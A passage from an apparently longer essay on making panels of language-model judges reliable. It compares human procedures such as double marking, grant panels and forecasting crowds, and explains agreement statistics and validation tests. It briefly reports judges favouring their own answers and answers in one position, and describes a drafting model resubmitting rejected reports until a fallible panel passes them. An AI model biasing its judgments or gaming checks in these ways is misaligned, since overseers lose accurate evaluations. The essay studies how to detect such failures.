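The summary is another weak point. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) identifies the facilitator's work as a possible source of bias in human studies, and a model that writes the summary can introduce bias too. If it writes that the judges of the pipe report "broadly approve" and omits judge C's remark about the missing source, the judges will be less well informed in the second round than if they had simply exchanged reasons.

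### Blind double marking

In blind double marking, two examiners mark the same work without seeing each other's marks, so the second can't anchor on the first mark. If the marks differ too much, a third examiner decides. The procedure protects candidates from one unusually harsh or careless marker.

The two markers could instead settle their differences by talking. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair, but not between reviewers from different pairs. This is a reason to prefer a separate third opinion, though it isn't direct evidence that a third marker improves accuracy.

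The procedure is efficient if the judges' errors are independent. For example, if each judge is right 80% of the time, the first two agree on 68% of reports and the third decides the other 32%. The final verdicts are right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three judges, but the procedure needs an average of only 2.32 judgements per report.

Calling in a third judge when the first two disagree is much less effective if the judges share errors. In the earlier example of the invented cost figure, the first two judges would disagree on only 14% of reports, so the third would be needed less often and the process would seem to be working well. But the first two would often agree on the wrong verdict, as Zhou and Lin's judges did.

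The human practice of hiding earlier verdicts from later judges is still worth copying, because models anchor on those verdicts and a program can easily withhold them. The third judge should also check a random sample of the verdicts where the first two agree, preferably with access to the sources.

### Panels that discuss and rescore

Grant panels usually combine separate reviews with a meeting, so that reviewers can correct misunderstandings and agree on how to use the scale. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested whether different panels would reach similar scores. The study divided 42 people with experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health into four panels, which assessed applications from the same pool of 25. In each panel, three reviewers scored an application before the meeting. The panel then discussed the half of its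 applications with the better scores, and the reviewers scored those again.

Pier and colleagues measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
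| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion therefore increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. For one application, the four panels' average scores from the assigned reviewers ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 before discussion and from 3.0 to 5.0 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is best. Pier and colleagues also recorded how reviewers negotiated what a score meant. In one meeting, the chair suggested that a 4 was too generous for an application with such serious faults, and all three reviewers changed their scores from 4 to 5, though they might have kept their original scores under a different chair.

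The evidence that agreement between panels fell is limited. At most 12 applications had final scores from more than one panel, and the increase in the range between panels was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). All 25 applications eventually won funding, so the differences in quality may have been small. Nobody knows the correct scores, so agreement between panels can't show whether their scores were accurate.

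Still, other studies had similar findings. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment with 65 applications in which discussion did not improve reliability. In some studies covered by *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, discussion moved only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. But low agreement isn't inevitable, as *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers for that European programme already agreed closely before their consensus meetings.

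One possible reason panels diverge is that each follows whoever speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020, using 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed. They asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion for 755 papers and the most negative reviewer to start it for the other 789. They also invited the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute later, so that the same people would take part either way.

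The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. The difference was not significant (p = 0.122), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 8 points in favour of the second group to 1 point in favour of the first.

Not everyone followed the request, so the test slightly understates how much the first speaker could matter. The most positive reviewer started 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Even after adjusting for incomplete compliance, the upper end of the interval implies an effect of only about 2 points. But all the reviewers had already written reviews and could read one another's, so the first speaker had little new to reveal. The result might be different in a panel that starts talking before its members have formed opinions.

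It is easy to have models write their verdicts before they see each other's assessments, but this may protect them less than it protects people. In the study by Xie and colleagues, models acting as conference chairs often sided with a vague majority. Models may also gain less from good arguments than people do, since Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through debate while weaker models did not.

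Models are well suited to both experiments, because a program can run the same discussion twice with a different first speaker, and can run several panels on the same items to measure whether discussion brings the panels' verdicts closer together. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had six groups of models rate each conference paper, so their data could be used to check whether it does.

### Averaging the answers of many small groups

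The divergence that makes a single grant panel unreliable can be useful when many groups answer the same question. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a live event. Participants first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, after which everyone answered all eight again alone.

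The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. Estimates for questions that people hadn't discussed improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain. The agreed answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of their members' first estimates, so the benefit depended on combining several groups.

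Discussion reduced bias. It also brought answers within each group closer together and moved the groups' average answers further apart, much as in the grant panels. Averaging across groups could then cancel some of their errors. After discussion, averaging estimates from people who had each been in a different group gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of estimates from complete groups.

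These results seem to conflict with the Zurich experiment, but the Zurich students saw only numbers, while these groups could explain their answers. Participants in a follow-up experiment with 100 people said they had mainly shared arguments, and none of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates was as accurate as the groups' agreed answers. The benchmark may also have been rather easy to beat, since extreme guesses can distort a plain average. The median of the whole crowd would have been a useful comparison.

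With models, this procedure helped groups of models from different companies but not groups of copies of one model. Another difference appeared after the discussion, when Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked models in the monitoring task for a private rating. Of 447 models, 417 repeated the agreed value, so the private ratings added almost nothing to the group's answer. Keeping several mixed groups apart and averaging their conclusions is therefore more promising than putting all the models into one large discussion.

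### Forecasting crowds

Forecasting allows a direct comparison between human and model crowds, because both can be scored against what actually happens. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions. The combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people. However, the models are now several generations old, and 31 questions were too few to detect a modest difference.

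Schneider and Schramm cite results published in 2025 from an AI forecasting tournament run by the site Metaculus, in which human experts outperformed systems based on language models by a significant margin. This is consistent with the 2024 study, because selected experts are stronger opponents than a general crowd. But current models are much more capable than those in the tournament, so we can't conclude from this result whether experts still lead.

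Comparisons with betting markets also conflict. Douven found that models did much worse than a market, while the small models that discussed the 2026 World Cup were statistically indistinguishable from one. However, the average of those models' separate forecasts wasn't significantly worse than the market either (p = 0.067), so the football result provides little evidence about the value of discussion.

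*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems that look up information have approached human accuracy on selected question sets. It warns that a model may have seen the outcome in its training data or in a document published after the forecast date. Live tournaments prevent both problems, but a fair comparison also needs people and models to answer the same questions at the same time with the same information.

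### Structured deliberation with typed moves

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, borrowed several features of human deliberation at once. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash defined the problem, a second explored options, a third challenged them and a fourth combined the results. The copies first wrote their views separately, then held a discussion in which they had to label each contribution as one of 14 moves, such as "propose", "challenge" or "bridge". If they couldn't agree, a fixed procedure chose an option. The final record included objections, a minority report and conditions for reopening the decision.

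Prakash compared this system with simpler ones on 45 tasks. Another Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Method | All tasks | Hidden-profile tasks | Routine tasks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed deliberation | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| One model | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four separate answers, with a judge choosing | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

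Typed deliberation beat free debate by 0.95 points on the 40 non-routine tasks, but about three fifths of that advantage came from ten software design tasks on which free debate did very badly. Overall, a single model did better than typed deliberation and used about 1/62 as many tokens.

The hidden-profile result is the most encouraging, but it covers only five tasks. The single model also received the full problem, so this tested combining different perspectives, not whether members reveal facts that only they know. All the participants were copies of one model, which may have limited what the roles could add. Versions without the roles, the typed moves or the final decision procedure scored slightly higher than the full system, but they were tested on only 25 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that any of these features made the system worse.

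The minority report may be the most useful part to borrow. Typed deliberation produced one in 98% of cases, and the other methods never did, although the single model listed more risks (10.5 on average, compared with 4.3) and more objections. A panel can preserve dissent without typed deliberation's 14 kinds of move. If two judges pass the pipe report and the third can't find its cost figure in the source, a program can attach that objection to the verdict and send both to the next stage, where another judge can check the objection.

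## How can one tell whether a group of judges is reliable?

Users of any panel need to know how often its verdicts are right. Agreement between judges is the easiest thing to measure because it requires no reference labels. But agreement alone doesn't show that the judges are right, since they can agree by making the same errors.

### Kappa and alpha

Suppose judges A and B each accept 90 of 100 reports. They both accept 85 and both reject 5, so they agree on 90%. Two judges who each accepted 90% of reports at random would still agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Verga and colleagues used, is therefore modest:

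$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.44.$$

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, here 0.10. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. With 180 acceptances and 20 rejections, $D_e$ is $2\times180\times20/(200\times199)=0.181$, so alpha is 0.45. Alpha also works with more than two judges, with missing labels, and with scores, where it can weight large gaps more heavily than small ones.

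Kappa and alpha are both low here because rejections are rare. Both coefficients can drop or become unstable when one label dominates, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement.

Researchers use these coefficients in human annotation, where there is often no answer key. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *AltRA-Test* that independent annotators who agree well above chance are probably responding to something real in the items. That inference depends on their independence, and shared errors can raise kappa. If two judges are each right 80% of the time, accept half of all reports and make independent errors, they agree on 68% of reports and kappa is 0.36. The judges in the earlier example of the invented cost figure were also right 80% of the time, but they agree on 86% of reports, which gives a kappa of 0.72.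 The second pair looks twice as reliable but is no more accurate, and it has fewer effective votes.

Judges can each agree well with people and still make many of the same errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two models marked answers to riddles from many cultures. Each agreed with the human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappa around 0.80 in both cases), yet the two models shared about two thirds of their errors.

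Consistency across repeated runs is also weak evidence that a judge is reliable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that gave almost the same verdicts on every run but clearly favoured answers in one position. The favoured position won about 63% and 69% of the time, although each pair of answers appeared in both orders.

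### Four judges and one ranking

Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Magis-Bench*, had four models mark 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. They measured how similarly the four ranked the 23 by Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $m$ is the number of judges and $n$ the number of models ranked. To get $S$, one adds up each model's ranks, takes the difference between each total and the average total, and sums the squares. $W$ is 1 if all the judges give the same ranking. Here it was 0.984.

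That is good evidence that another similar judge would have produced nearly the same ranking. But the ranking was fairly easy to produce, because the models' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10 and averaging over 74 questions removes most disagreements about single answers. The same judges could have a much lower $W$ on 23 models of similar quality. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly reports that another statistic depended more on the set of responses than on the judge's error rate.

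$W$ also depends only on order, so a judge can be far too generous without lowering it. It can stay high even when judges favour themselves. GPT-5.1 ranked itself third, while the other three judges put it fourth, fifth and fifth. Pires and colleagues checked for self-preference by comparing each judge's score for itself with the other judges' average. GPT-5.1 scored itself 0.22 below that average, but it scored the other four leading models 0.55 to 0.79 below the other judges' average, so relative to its own strict standards it scored itself about half a point higher. This might be bias, or GPT-5.1's score might reflect real merits that the other judges' scores did not.

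Leaving out any one judge moved no model by more than two places, so no single judge determined the result. This check can't reveal a preference that all four judges share, such as one for long, formal answers. The judges also gave an average of 9.96 to answers written with access to the marking scheme. They can evidently recognise an answer that covers the scheme, but that is easier than finding a subtle legal error in a mediocre one. No human examiner marked the answers, and Pires and colleagues warn that agreement between judges doesn't show that their marks are correct.

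Tests without reference labels can rule out bad judges and fragile conclusions. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used five judges and seven measures to compare two models that coach dental hygiene students. One model led in 29 of the 35 combinations, but the lead wasn't statistically clear, and it arose partly because some of the other model's answers had been cut short. The researchers left it to human experts to determine whether any judge was right.

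### What to compare a panel with

Once there are reference labels, how reliable a panel looks depends on what it is compared with. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had four models, each with three kinds of prompt, assess the emotional support that chatbots gave queer teenagers. A vote across models and prompts matched the human majority 63% of the time. The twelve combinations of model and prompt averaged 57% and the best reached 66%, so the vote did better than a judge picked at random would on average, but worse than the best judge.

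A fair test should include both comparisons, but the best judge must be chosen on separate items. Suppose each of nine judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. On a test of 100 items, the top scorer will get about 86% on average, by luck alone. The separate items should also resemble the real work, because a judge's rank can change with the task. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth on a test of objective correctness.

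For a panel that holds discussions, the most important comparison is with a plain vote that uses the same number of model calls. Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams did better than their own first answers but worse than such a vote, so the choice of baseline reversed the conclusion.

Comparisons between models and people also need equal numbers of each. A panel of three models that is right 85% of the time would beat one person who is right 80% of the time, but it would lose to a majority vote of three such people with independent errors, which is right 89.6% of the time. The test items must also have answers that the models can't have seen in training, as the forecasting results showed.

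### Correcting a measured pass rate

Often nobody needs the verdict on each report, only the share of reports that are sound. Let $\theta$ be that share. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it accepts a sound report, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it rejects an unsound one. The share it accepts is then

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

If 20% of reports are sound, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8, the judge accepts $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.2=34\%$. Most of the error comes from the many unsound reports, a fifth of which get through. Solving for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

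$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.34+0.8-1}{0.8+0.9-1}=0.20.$$

The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. It also works for a panel if $q_1$ and $q_0$ describe the panel's final verdict.

To estimate these two rates, people have to label some sound and some unsound reports that the judge has also assessed. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, 100 labels of each kind give a 95% interval of about 11% to 29% for the example. Narrowing it to five points either side takes about 670 labels in total, or 450 if most of them go to unsound reports. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected pass rate there is zero, so the interval can only extend upwards.

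People could get the same precision without the judge by labelling a random sample of about 250. So for a single pass rate, this correction uses more labels than it saves. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tried on one set of chatbot comparisons, though on an easier set, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's judgements worked better than using human labels alone.

The correction is more useful when the same labels are reused for many systems, because it remains valid if the share of sound reports changes. But it requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and they may change if a new model makes more convincing mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a similar extension.

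### How many labels can a judge save?

A better method for a single system is to label a random sample and use it both to estimate the pass rate directly and to check the judge. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that even the best unbiased method needs at least $1-\rho^2$ times as many labels as would be needed without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.35, so the judge can at best reduce the number of labels needed from 250 to about 160.

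They also prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and an older judge marks 85% of its answers correctly. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

This limit assumes that judging is no easier than doing the task. A judge with a reference answer or access to the sources may make far fewer mistakes than the model it assesses. If it makes half as many, the minimum share of labels still needed falls from half to a quarter. In tests with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

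High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. The judge described earlier, which accepts every draft, is usually right when most drafts are sound, but it doesn't reduce that number.

### Can a model replace a human judge?

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test asks whether a model would be a reasonable substitute for one more person. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

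1. Leave out one person. On each item, compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person ($\rho^f$) and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
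4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as the person on 84% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 90%. The model is 6 points behind, but with an allowance of 10 points and enough items, it still counts as the winner. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price. The allowance for experts is generous.

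This test relies on comparing the same people across many items. Omar and colleagues' newer version needs only three human labels per item, and different people can label different items. It replaces one of the three with the model's label and checks that disagreement, measured as $1-\alpha$, doesn't rise by more than a tenth. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with one standard prompt. They passed in 47% with the best prompt for each case, but picking the prompt after seeing the results overstates how well the models do. On one image dataset with a separate answer key, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

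*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tests a judge in two steps. The first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 between the judge's scores and the average of three people's scores. A judge that marks everything too low can still pass, because correlation ignores a constant difference. The second step therefore uses kappa. It takes the judge's average kappa with the three people, subtracts the people's average kappa with one another, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the people's kappas. A result between −1 and 1 counts as human-like. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so these limits are rough.

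Of 54 judges, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. Four of the 27 scored above 1, meaning they agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues do not determine whether these "super-consistent" judges are more reliable or miss subtleties. A judge could score above 1 just by being more accurate than people. If people are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, two people agree on 82% of the questions, while a perfect judge agrees with each person on 90%.

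All three tests examine one judge at a time. Three models could each pass and still make the same mistakes, so replacing a whole human panel with them requires a separate test of their combined verdict.

### When experts disagree

These tests also reward a judge for agreeing with the majority. In the alternative annotator test, a model that always predicts the majority label gets a perfect score. This makes sense when the minority is mistaken, but not when the question has more than one defensible answer.

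*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that three examiners and 26 models gave the same 15 Thai bar examination essays. Agreement (alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models. On ten of the essays, alpha was 0.75 for both panels. The difference came entirely from the other five, which all answered one question. The official rules for that question didn't specify how to mark a correct conclusion that omits the decisive statute. On the disputed answers, two examiners gave 6 to 8 out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2.

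None of the 26 models consistently marked like the third examiner, and 22 were in or near the majority's range. This classification rests on only three answers and one dissenting examiner, so it's weak evidence about models in general. Still, the split among the examiners revealed a gap in the rules that the models' agreement would have hidden.

In such a case, reporting the majority label as the truth is misleading. A test can instead compare the spread of the models' verdicts with the spread of the experts', or the examiners can fill the gap in the rules and mark again. Omar and colleagues suggest testing a model separately against each group of people when the groups are known. When they aren't, a stricter version of their test fails a model that makes the labels much less or much more consistent than people's own.

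### Changing one thing at a time

If judges read one another's work, their final verdicts don't show who influenced whom. One can find out by using a program to repeat the process with a single change.

| Change | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| None: rerun from the start | How much the verdicts vary by chance |
| Reverse one judge's verdict before the others see it | How far the others follow that judge |
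| Change the order of the speakers | Whether early speakers have more influence |
| Remove one judge | Whether the panel does better or worse without it |

Rerunning the judges unchanged comes first because it provides the baseline. If reruns alone change 8% of final verdicts and reversing judge A's verdict changes 20%, the reversal probably accounts for about 12 percentage points. A rerun can't reveal errors the judges share, since they are likely to repeat them.

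Reversing a judge's verdict is informative only if the test both replaces right verdicts with wrong ones and replaces wrong verdicts with right ones, because judges that ignore a false verdict may ignore every verdict. A good panel changes its verdict more often when the replacement is right. The judge's rationale should also be changed to match the new verdict. If judge C's verdict on the pipe report changes from "reject" to "accept" but its remark about the missing source stays, the other judges may be reacting to the contradiction.

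When judges vote separately, removing one takes only a recount, as with the four judges in *Magis-Bench*. In a discussion, removing a judge changes the messages the others read, so the program has to run the discussion again. Judge C might hardly ever cast the deciding vote but still make the remarks that lead A and B to correct themselves.

Even a complete set of these tests on the panel can't replace a test of the whole pipeline. Suppose a panel wrongly accepts 20% of unsound reports, and the drafting model resubmits each rejected report up to four times without fixing the fault. If the panel's errors are independent across attempts, $1-0.8^5=67\%$ of unsound reports eventually pass. Real errors tend to repeat, so the true figure would be lower, but testing the panel once per report wouldn't show this increase. Similarly, in the REPA experiments, the same false input did far more damage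 in some workflows than in others.

One can test the whole pipeline by running a mix of sound reports and reports with known faults through it and following each to the final decision. People who have opened the sources should then check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected reports. If they check only the accepted ones, they will miss any sound reports that were rejected.
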